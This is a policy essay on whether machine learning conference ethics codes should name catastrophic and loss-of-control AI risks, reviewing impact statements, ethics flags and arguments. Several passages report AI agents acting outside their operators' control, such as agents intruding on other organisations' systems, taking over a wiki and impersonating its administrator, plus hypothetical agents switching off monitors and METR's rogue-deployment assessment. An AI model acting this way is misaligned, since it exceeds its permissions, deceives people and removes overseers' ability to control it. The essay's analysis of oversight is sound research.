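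How much support a reviewer gets depends largely on the area chair and on how specific the concern is. Both conferences warn reviewers against vague criticism. The authors and the area chair could easily dismiss a comment like "This could lead to loss of control." A reviewer would be harder to dismiss if they pointed to the experiments in which agents disabled the monitor, asked whether the agents did so again when the authors restarted it, and proposed a test to find out.

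## What have authors and ethics reviewers raised in practice?

When authors and ethics reviewers at NeurIPS discuss harm, they write mostly about bias, privacy, surveillance, fake content and badly sourced data. The main studies of their statements and reviews include one example of an author mentioning biochemical weapons and one of an author mentioning misalignment, but none reports loss of control as a theme. The researchers mostly looked for common topics, and the organisers searched for problems they already knew about, so the published results may have missed a few people who raised loss of control.

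### The statements of 2020

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020 but gave little guidance, so that year is the best for finding out which harms authors think of unprompted. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

Authors opted out of the statement in about 10% of the papers, for example by writing "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation papers, compared with 2% for applications. The high rate for optimisation matters for loss of control because these papers typically present general-purpose methods. Three-quarters of the theory papers still had some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had said authors could skip it for very theoretical work.

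The average statement was 169 words long. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on theirs. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ashurst and colleagues describe the statement's detailed discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. They don't mention loss of control among its subjects, though few papers that year were more relevant to powerful general-purpose AI.

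Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all the statements to find themes. Among the words related to society, authors used "privacy" 403 times, "biases" 334 times, "fairness" 243 times, "autonomous" 240 times and "safety" 202 times. The 30 most frequent such words don't include "catastrophic", "extinction" or anything similar, but "safety" ranked last of the 30, so a word could have appeared 200 times without making the list. The counts also don't show what authors meant by "safety", which could refer to a car's brakes or to an AI agent that resists correction.

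Nanayakkara and colleagues avoided the problem of ambiguous words by closely reading a sample of 300 statements. In Ashurst and colleagues' summary of that work, the issues identified were bias (24% of statements), robustness and reliability (21%), privacy (19%), the environment (10%), interpretability (10%) and labour (6%). Catastrophe and long-term risk aren't on that list, but they may have come up too rarely to count as a theme. Six statements about AI escaping human control, for example, would be only 2% of the sample.

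Authors also understood the task very differently. According to Ashurst and colleagues, some discussed only positive effects, and others considered only harms that their own work newly introduced. NeurIPS hadn't told authors how far ahead to look, and some looked only for immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. An author who looks only six months ahead will leave out most catastrophic risks, even if they take them seriously.

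### After the checklist replaced the statement

Far fewer authors discussed impacts after NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate statement. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the NeurIPS 2021 papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact". They found discussions of impacts in 768 papers (33%) and read a random sample of 231.

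The two examples closest to catastrophic risk and loss of control come from these papers. In one, the authors wrote that their work could help people develop biochemical weapons. In the other, the authors discussed misalignment risks and suggested using human preference data to "fine-tune and filter trained agents before deployment". This concern with how agents themselves might behave is unusual, since authors more often worried about what users might do. But it stops well short of loss of control, because the remedy assumes that developers can still correct the agents or keep them from being deployed.

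Liu and colleagues don't report how many authors mentioned catastrophic or loss-of-control risks. They remark that authors kept repeating a short list of malicious uses, mainly deepfakes, fake news and invasive surveillance. They also remark that the uses authors mentioned varied widely in severity. Malicious users appeared in 14% of the statements. In 8%, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact.

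Some authors argued that their paper had the same negative impacts as the rest of its subfield and no new ones. For example, one group wrote that clustering methods in general raise fairness and privacy issues, but that they didn't expect their own method to make these issues worse. Almost anyone who makes AI agents slightly more capable could make the same argument about loss of control.

Only 11% of statements in the sample proposed a way to reduce the harms they described, and 2% reported that the authors had already implemented one.

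There is less evidence about recent papers. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviews one small field and concludes that researchers seldom write ethics statements and often don't engage with the implications of their work when they do. It criticises NeurIPS for putting broader impacts in a "long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach a paper's readers. NeurIPS does publish the checklist, so the complaint is presumably that few people read that far. Music generators are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the review is better evidence about how much effort authors put into ethics statements than about which harms they consider.

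Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, argue that researchers who try to make AI safer or fairer often assume their work is inherently beneficial and so don't discuss the harm it could do. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't count how many papers have this problem. If they are right, research on loss of control could have it too. A team that trains a deceptive model to study deception might describe the paper as purely protective and not consider what others could do with the model.

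Repeating the 2020 studies would also be harder now, because authors can discuss impacts anywhere in a paper. Wielinga's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, compared Gemini 3.0 Flash with human annotators on about 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024. On the broader impacts question, the model agreed with the humans only about 65% of the time. It often answered "no" because a paper had no section headed "Broader Impacts", while the humans had found relevant remarks elsewhere. The annotators also agreed with each other less on this question than on the more factual ones. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need a clear definition of what counts as discussing an impact.

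There seems to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the ready-made impact statement. A text search could produce one, because authors can copy the statement verbatim.

### Four recent checklists

Four papers posted online in 2025 and 2026 include completed NeurIPS checklists, which show how authors answer the conference's questions in practice. NeurIPS may not have accepted these papers, because authors often post their work whatever a conference decides. All four are about methods for training or modifying models, or about how models work, so they could lead to a catastrophe only through many intermediate steps. In each case the authors answered "yes" when asked whether the research conforms with the Code of Ethics.

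*ModHiFi* (2025) presents a way to identify which components of a trained model matter most for its predictions, so that people can modify the model. Asked about broader impacts, the authors answered "no" because the work is "foundational research and not tied to any particular applications". NeurIPS explicitly excuses papers on generic methods from discussing remote harms, so the answer is legitimate, and it is more candid than a vague "yes".

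*Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train models that reason about long videos. Its authors answered "yes" and wrote that the paper discusses positive and negative impacts, "especially in the resource limited application", but their answer doesn't identify a harm. A system that can follow hours of video has an obvious use in surveillance, which has its own heading in the Code. A reviewer would have to read the paper to see whether the authors had considered that use.

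*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), which also concerns reinforcement learning, gives two examples of benefits: more reliable language models for scientific research and for complex problem solving. It describes harms only as "potential negative impacts". Ashurst and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2020, when authors used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative".

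The most informative checklist answer is in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Looped models pass information through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation before they answer. The paper calls its own impact "negligible" but says the field has "clear potential negative impacts", which it discusses in the appendices. This resembles the subfield argument from 2021, except that this paper takes responsibility for discussing the subfield's problems. One such problem could be that looped models do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't read it as they can read written steps. The checklist answer doesn't name any of the impacts, so readers have to check the appendices to see whether this is one of them.

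None of the four answers mentions mass harm or loss of control, and the checklist didn't require it. Four papers can't show what is typical, but they show how little a reviewer can learn from a "yes". The checklist contains only the authors' answers, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer raised an ethical concern.

### What reviewers have flagged

NeurIPS has published more about the ethical concerns reviewers flag than about those authors raise. In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, according to Samy Bengio and colleagues. The next table shows the areas of concern in the main track in 2022 and 2023, using figures NeurIPS published after the 2023 conference. Reviewers could select several areas for one paper.

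| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
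| **Papers flagged** | **265** | **362** | **395** |

A reviewer worried about loss of control would probably have chosen "Inappropriate potential applications and impact", the area flagged most often in 2021. The numbers don't show the reason for each flag, but Samy Bengio and colleagues describe the most common issues that year, including generators of fake text, images and voices, biometric surveillance, withdrawn datasets, security flaws that researchers hadn't properly disclosed, and poor treatment of crowdworkers. None of these involves mass deaths or a system that people can't stop, though a single flag about either wouldn't have made a list of common issues.

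Luccioni and colleagues count 419 flagged papers in the main track for 2022 instead of 362, and 81 in the datasets track instead of 112. NeurIPS labelled its later figures preliminary and didn't explain the difference.

Of the 419 main-track papers, 115 had a flag but no category. The organisers examined all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Reviewers also left more than 112 main-track flags unexplained, and Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the process didn't let reviewers add reasons beyond the categories provided. So if a reviewer had flagged a paper out of concern about uncontrollable agents, the organisers might have had to guess why, and could easily have decided there was no issue.

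The results for datasets were clearer. Of the 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed issues, such as problems with consent, privacy, biometric data or web scraping. The organisers considered the issues minor in two papers and serious in 25. In the other four, the problems were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

As in 2021, the organisers ran a keyword search for papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. The keywords covered topics such as surveillance, facial recognition and generating biometric data, so the search would probably have missed a paper on agents that resist interruption. The 2022 figures therefore don't rule out that some submissions raised loss-of-control concerns.

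In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 papers across both tracks, or 3.77% of submissions. NeurIPS reported that the rate of flags for bias had nearly tripled, but it seems to have divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. With the 2023 total, the share of flagged main-track papers with a bias concern rose from 13% to 31%. Part of that rise may be artificial, because reviewers had to choose an area in 2023, while 118 flags in 2022 had no area or "I don't know".

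The number of flagged papers almost doubled in 2024, when NeurIPS (2024) counted 958, or 5.48% of submissions. There were 377 ethics reviewers, slightly fewer than the year before. If each paper had two ethics reviewers, as in 2021, each volunteer would have had about five papers on average, the most Chen and Lakkaraju had asked anyone to take. Reviewers with a full load have little time to read up on an unfamiliar risk. The total doesn't show how many papers reviewers flagged for safety.

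Whether a paper gets flagged depends a lot on who reviews it. In 2021, according to Samy Bengio and colleagues, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. To test the consistency of reviewing, NeurIPS also sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't random, but a paper flagged by one committee usually wasn't flagged by the other. These figures cover all ethical concerns, including familiar ones. Reviewers would probably be even less consistent about loss of control, which no category mentions.

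### What ethics reviewers have asked for

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. The 50 papers included every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review, plus a few rejected papers whose authors had made their reviews public. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers weren't public, so if an ethics reviewer objected to a paper over catastrophic risk that year, the objection could well be in those reviews.

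In the public reviews, ethics reviewers wrote about bias, questionable datasets, privacy, surveillance and environmental costs. They also asked for missing documentation, such as details on the approval of research with human participants. Liu and colleagues report no reviews about mass deaths or loss of control.

Ethics reviewers were willing to speculate about harms. One wrote that voice conversion technology might help white supremacists harass people. Another warned that a method for identifying individuals from their decisions might interest marketers and the police. Neither reviewer waited for evidence that anyone had used the research this way. So a general reluctance to discuss uncertain harms probably does not explain the lack of comments on loss of control. Perhaps few of the reviewers had thought about the subject, or none of these papers seemed relevant to it.

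Ethics reviewers sometimes criticized papers on general-purpose methods too. One called a paper "a very 'upstream' methodological contribution" but still thought it should have discussed possible applications and their implications for society. Another ethics reviewer made a similar request, and the authors promised to add applications in social robotics and surveillance. A reviewer could likewise request that a paper on long-running agents discuss loss of control.

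But ethics reviewers sometimes used the subfield argument themselves. In 14 of the 96 reviews, they described a paper's problem as part of a larger one in its field, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One wrote that the potential misuse of an image-generation method wasn't "particularly unique" to that method and didn't preclude acceptance.

Most recommendations were modest. About two-thirds of the reviews asked authors to add something, and only 6% asked them to remove something. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and 27% asked for steps to reduce harm. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, because its authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes in time. It accepted eight others on the condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight eventually got in.

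NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. That gap is weak evidence that a flag lowers a paper's chance of acceptance. Samy Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers only because they didn't like them, such as for poorly presented results, and those papers would have done badly anyway.

Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether there was an ethical issue in about 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. Both saw an issue in about 39% and neither did in about 35%. If experts disagree this often about fairly familiar problems, one ethics reviewer's opinion on whether a training method contributes to loss of control shouldn't carry much weight alone.

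This analysis would be difficult to repeat for 2026 because NeurIPS lets authors keep their ethics reviews private. Authors have an obvious reason to withhold a damaging review, so the public reviews will probably be milder than the full set.

### Whether a flag changes the research

The best evidence on what happens to flagged research comes from a third large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of these, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of the withdrawn or rejected papers and compared them with the originals.

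In 217 cases, the authors had made no visible change related to the ethical concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms. They had changed the research itself or how they handled it in only 76 papers (17%), for example by adding safety evaluations, removing personal identifiers or tightening access to data.

These figures may understate the effect of flags, because a team that abandoned a project after a flag wouldn't have produced a later version to compare. They may also overstate it, since authors could have made some of the 76 changes for other reasons. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews to find out, but only three took part. One of them, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods essentially unchanged.

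Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. This would be a particular problem for a loss-of-control concern, which usually needs further experiments to settle. For example, authors whose agents had switched off a monitoring tool might promise to investigate why. If the conference rejected the paper, they could submit it elsewhere without investigating, and the new reviewers might never learn that anyone had asked.

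## Should conference codes cover these risks explicitly?

Authors and reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML seem to raise loss of control very rarely, and neither conference prompts them to. The obvious remedy is to name it in the codes. A modest version would add mass-casualty harm and AI systems that escape human control to the harms authors should consider, without changing the grounds for rejection. A more ambitious version would let organisers reject a paper for adding to such risks. Several strong objections to the ambitious version barely apply to the modest one.

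### The case for naming them

The simplest argument for explicit coverage is the severity of the risks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika treat the risk from a hazard as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by people's ability to cope. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no limit. The formula is only notional, and the division by zero illustrates that people can recover from most disasters, and learn from them, but not from a permanent one.

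Arguments that rely on infinity are easy to abuse. Taken at face value, this one would give a paper with the faintest link to extinction more scrutiny than a paper that will certainly help a police force track protesters. A finite version is enough to justify putting the subject on the list. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, and under the NeurIPS Code, authors should already consider far smaller harms. But severity doesn't show how much a particular paper adds to the danger.

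The argument from professional responsibility starts from a view NeurIPS accepted in its 2023 reviewer guidelines, which quote Hecht and colleagues' remark that researchers can no longer "simply assume" that their work benefits the world on balance. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues argue in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022) that nobody can anticipate the consequences of AI research without the researchers' help. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) and helped set norms for the field. By contrast, the United States created its advisory board on the misuse of biomedical research only after the anthrax attacks of 2001. A conference that wants to follow the Asilomar example has to act while some of its members still consider the harm speculative.

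Prunkl and colleagues warn that an impact requirement can wrongly suggest that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work's ethics, when reducing harm takes many kinds of people. It is therefore easier to defend requiring researchers to report what they know about a system's behaviour than requiring them to predict what society will do with it.

The third argument is that conference codes should be consistent with regulation and company policy. European and Californian rules now name loss of control, and some companies have policies on closely related dangers. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the risks of automating AI research and has set an early-warning threshold for them, but the NeurIPS checklist has no question about those risks.

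This inconsistency is odd but not necessarily a mistake, since a conference has no duty to copy rules written for a few large developers. The argument from consistency is more useful as an answer to people who say the idea is too vague to write down, because European regulators have written it down and companies that sign their code have to work with the result.

### Is the present wording already broad enough?

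Opponents can fairly argue that NeurIPS doesn't need an amendment, because the safety heading in its Code already covers deaths on any scale. Naming particular dangers may also lead readers to assume that others aren't covered, and specific wording goes out of date quickly.

A small survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger gives that last point some support. They questioned 25 AI researchers about AI systems that automate AI research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

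But broad wording lets authors raise a risk without prompting them to think of it. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any potential environmental, health, societal or other impacts of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental impacts, none mentioned future effects on society, and most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. NeurIPS had a similar experience with its own broad question in 2020.

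The objection is about half right. Naming mass deaths in the NeurIPS Code would mainly remind readers of something it already covers, but a reviewer who raises loss of control has to rely on a generous reading of the Code and can lose the argument. The objection is much weaker at ICML, which has no safety heading. Listing some risks also needn't exclude others, as the NeurIPS Code's introduction to its headings shows.

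### Is the risk too speculative to review?

ICML's exemption for "speculative" applications reflects a common worry that reviewers can't assess such risks. Some of the best support for this worry comes from Cotra (2026), who takes loss-of-control risk very seriously. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* calls the science of this risk "nascent" and adds that even this is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Conference reviewers are volunteers with only the paper and limited time, so they can't measure the risk if specialists with access to the models can't.

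Whether the risk is also too speculative to mention is a separate matter, and depends on what researchers believe and what has actually happened.

#### What researchers believe

In the standard survey, from 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

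*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, on other survey questions with different wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, although a majority were still optimistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the respondents as researchers at top AI conferences, so they are much the same kind of people who write and review papers for NeurIPS and ICML.

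When the typical member of a field sees a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, the field can't easily dismiss the subject as fantasy. But the answers are three years old, and they don't measure belief in loss of control, because the question covers every route from AI to disaster, including wars and engineered diseases.

Newer evidence is weaker. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but someone could hold that policy view because of job losses or cyberattacks. In the survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 of the 25 researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. This result is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

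In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories know the technology well, but because they chose to sign, their number doesn't show how common the view is among their colleagues. Self-selection can distort such figures greatly. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate on a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

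*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models learn from what people have written, so their answers are better evidence about the literature than about the risk.

#### What has happened

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported growing evidence of AI abilities that could undermine human control, but judged those abilities still insufficient for a loss of control. It also reported that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was. The evidence has changed considerably since then.

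METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

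Real incidents followed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) refers to several cases over a few months in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Moody (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Some posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a near-identical Latin one.

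Moody objects to calling any of this "rogue" behaviour, because the word treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. The objection is reasonable, and people who draft ethics codes should take it seriously. They could refer instead to systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them, which requires no theory about what an agent wants. The events are still real, and Moody describes parts of the wiki episode as worrying.

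The most discussed evidence concerns speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is accelerating the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

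Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

The November assessment mostly measures progress on tasks with clear answers, and it shouldn't be treated as evidence that an AI system is about to escape. Such progress reflects capability, which is only one of the three things that Bengio and colleagues say a loss of control would require. A company could double its research speed with perfectly obedient models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the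 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The assessment is more relevant to timing. If capabilities improve twice as fast and research on oversight doesn't keep up, people have less time to notice a problem and fix it. Ethics codes change slowly, so a conference that waits for clear proof could easily act several model generations too late.

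Informed people still disagree widely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That is much more alarming than METR's judgment about the July models, but both could be right, since later models could pose a serious risk even if the July models pose a low one.

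The last step, in which people try to regain control and can't, can still fairly be called speculative, but earlier steps, such as evading restrictions or acting without permission, have already happened.

Even for the last step, other professions deal with dangers they can't measure well. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Conference reviewers lack an insurer's actuaries and financial stake, so the comparison supports asking about the risk more than it supports grading the answer. Cotra's point that the science is immature remains a strong argument against rejecting papers because of anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

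### Can anyone blame a single paper?

NeurIPS acknowledged in its 2023 guidelines that real-world impact is hard to trace to one paper. Suppose twenty papers each make AI agents slightly better at planning, remembering or using software tools, and a company combines all twenty in a product that evades its operators' control. If any one paper had not been written, the product would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps a few weeks later, so it is hard to say that any of the teams did something wrong.

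Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the underlying assumption that a contribution must be direct to count. Older methods of safety analysis look for a root cause that sets off a chain of events ending in an accident. Complex systems often don't fail that way, because they contain feedback loops and many causes that act together. They argue that it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed, including remote or indirect ones. The factors they list include the quality of monitoring tools, the cost of safety features, competitive pressure, and a field's safety culture, meaning the attitudes of the people who build the systems.

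Their immediate aim was to defend safety research, such as work on detecting anomalies, that can make accidents less likely without fixing any specific failure. The same reasoning applies to research that adds to a danger. A technique that makes monitoring harder can make accidents more likely, even if it doesn't cause any particular one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a similar systems approach to loss of control itself. It studies cases in which AI was one component of a larger control system to identify characteristics likely to contribute to a broader loss of control.

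Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain why small contributions might matter. They measure reliability in "nines", where a probability of success *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. For most risks, some level of reliability is good enough, but for a permanent catastrophe, they argue, each additional nine is still very valuable because it makes the catastrophe ten times less likely. On that view, it is worth having many researchers each reduce the risk a little.

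The NeurIPS Code already covers one harm of this kind. Under its environment heading, authors should consider greenhouse gas emissions, although no single training run noticeably affects the climate. Nobody seems to read this as an accusation that each author is causing climate change. The parallel is imperfect because researchers can measure emissions and add them up, but they have no unit for a paper's contribution to loss of control.

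The main weakness of the systems view is that it has no natural limit. Almost any advance in machine learning contributes indirectly to powerful AI, and the existing exemptions for general-purpose methods are meant to avoid this problem. A sensible limit would be to ask about this contribution only when a paper changes how well people can monitor, correct or stop an AI system. That would exclude a new optimiser but include the training method that lets agents work for days unsupervised. It would also mostly remove the attribution problem, because authors can describe how their method affects oversight without accepting blame for what other people later build.

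### Do volunteer reviewers know enough?

Srikumar and colleagues report that some AI researchers have said they lack the expertise to evaluate the consequences of their work. Prunkl and colleagues argue that perhaps nobody should ask a computer scientist to assess the ethics, since nobody would ask an ethicist whether a notion of fairness is computationally feasible. They add that shallow assessments may crowd out serious study and give readers a false sense of security.

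If a form had a box for loss of control and the reviewer left it empty, some readers would assume that an expert had checked. Reviewers might also judge these risks inconsistently. University boards that review research on human participants have a much narrower and better-defined task, yet studies have found large differences in how they judge similar projects.

Loss of control may nevertheless suit these reviewers better than several subjects already on the list. It raises questions about machine learning, such as whether an agent switched off its monitor, how often it did so and whether the experiment would have detected it. A typical NeurIPS reviewer is much better qualified to assess these than to decide whether a dataset complies with copyright law or a surveillance tool violates human rights. Conferences would not need to ask reviewers to estimate the chance of human extinction, which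 they are poorly qualified to do.

In the nanoscience experiment, applicants who listed only minor risks said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth", while those who dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other fields. This suggests answering the objection by supplying examples and recruiting a few people who know the subject. The objection is also a good reason to keep the reviewer's role small, but it would justify leaving the subject out only if reviewers had to reach a verdict on it.

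### Should laboratories and governments handle it?

Research reaches conferences late. By the time a reviewer reads a paper, the team has finished the experiments and may have posted the paper online, so rejecting the paper won't keep the method secret. Companies can intervene much earlier, and they have the models, the internal records and the staff. Governments can impose penalties that matter to a large company. *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the US government for tools to control the speed of AI development. Much of the most sensitive work will never be submitted to a conference. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers, and a company that withholds such findings from a risk assessment is unlikely to submit them to NeurIPS.

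For these reasons, nobody should rely on conferences as the main defence. But the better-placed institutions have problems of their own. According to the same statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. METR (2026) found that the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

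Outside evaluation has gaps too. For its report on the four companies, METR let each one withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact what they had shared, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend firmly and not very relevant to the main conclusions. METR disclosed these limitations itself, and they are to be expected when an evaluator depends on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates.

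Government rules leave other gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that requirements triggered by public release don't cover AI that a company uses internally to do research. A university group that publishes a way to make agents harder to interrupt has no duties under the European or Californian rules on the largest models, and a conference may be the only institution that asks the group about safety.

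Conferences are therefore best placed to deal with published methods, especially those developed by people whom no regulator supervises. They can also help the other institutions. Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers who anticipate a problem early can shorten the delay between a new technology and the rules for it. A few hundred honest paragraphs on how new methods affect oversight would be useful to a regulator who has no other way to learn what is coming.

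### Would a rule chill research or take sides?

In 2023, NeurIPS told reviewers that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery. This addressed a concern among researchers, who feared that ethics review could restrict open inquiry, as Srikumar and colleagues report. The early record gave them some reason to worry. Of the 13 papers that NeurIPS sent to its ethics advisers in 2020, it rejected four and accepted seven only on condition that the authors made changes, according to Prunkl and colleagues.

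A rule on loss of control could particularly harm safety research. Researchers sometimes have to train a deceptive model to study how models deceive their operators. Their papers describe dangerous behaviour openly, so they would attract flags, while a team that never looked for such behaviour would have nothing to report. Some researchers might respond by testing less or by describing an incident as a software fault, which would be worse than having no rule.

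However, naming a risk is compatible with "guide, not limit", because a list of harms to consider is a form of guidance. In the sentence before that phrase, NeurIPS describes education and disclosure as a large part of the goal of ethics review, and it has very rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds since 2020. The chilling effect would come mainly from a rule that made dangerous findings grounds for rejection. The organisers could reduce it further by telling reviewers to credit papers for reporting such findings, as ICML already does for frankness about negative impact.

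A conference can also publish a paper with a statement about ethical concerns, instead of rejecting it or saying nothing. In 2015, SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, accepted a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's web browsers without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take the case as a warning that ethical oversight works poorly when a community hasn't agreed on its norms.

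Machine learning researchers disagree about whether conference codes should cover these risks explicitly. Some think that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and they could see an amendment as a victory for those who focus on extinction. In 2021, Prunkl and colleagues listed polarisation of the research community among the possible effects of impact requirements. The subject has since become part of US politics. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls to slow AI development, while between 55% and 77% of American adults in five 2026 polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In the polls that gave results by party, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. An amendment now could look like a political statement even if it wasn't intended as one.

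Leaving these risks out isn't neutral either. The NeurIPS code already names greenhouse gases, surveillance and discrimination, all politically contested, and asking authors to consider them doesn't commit NeurIPS to a particular policy. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could still give a good-faith answer to a question about monitoring and explain why they consider the risk small.

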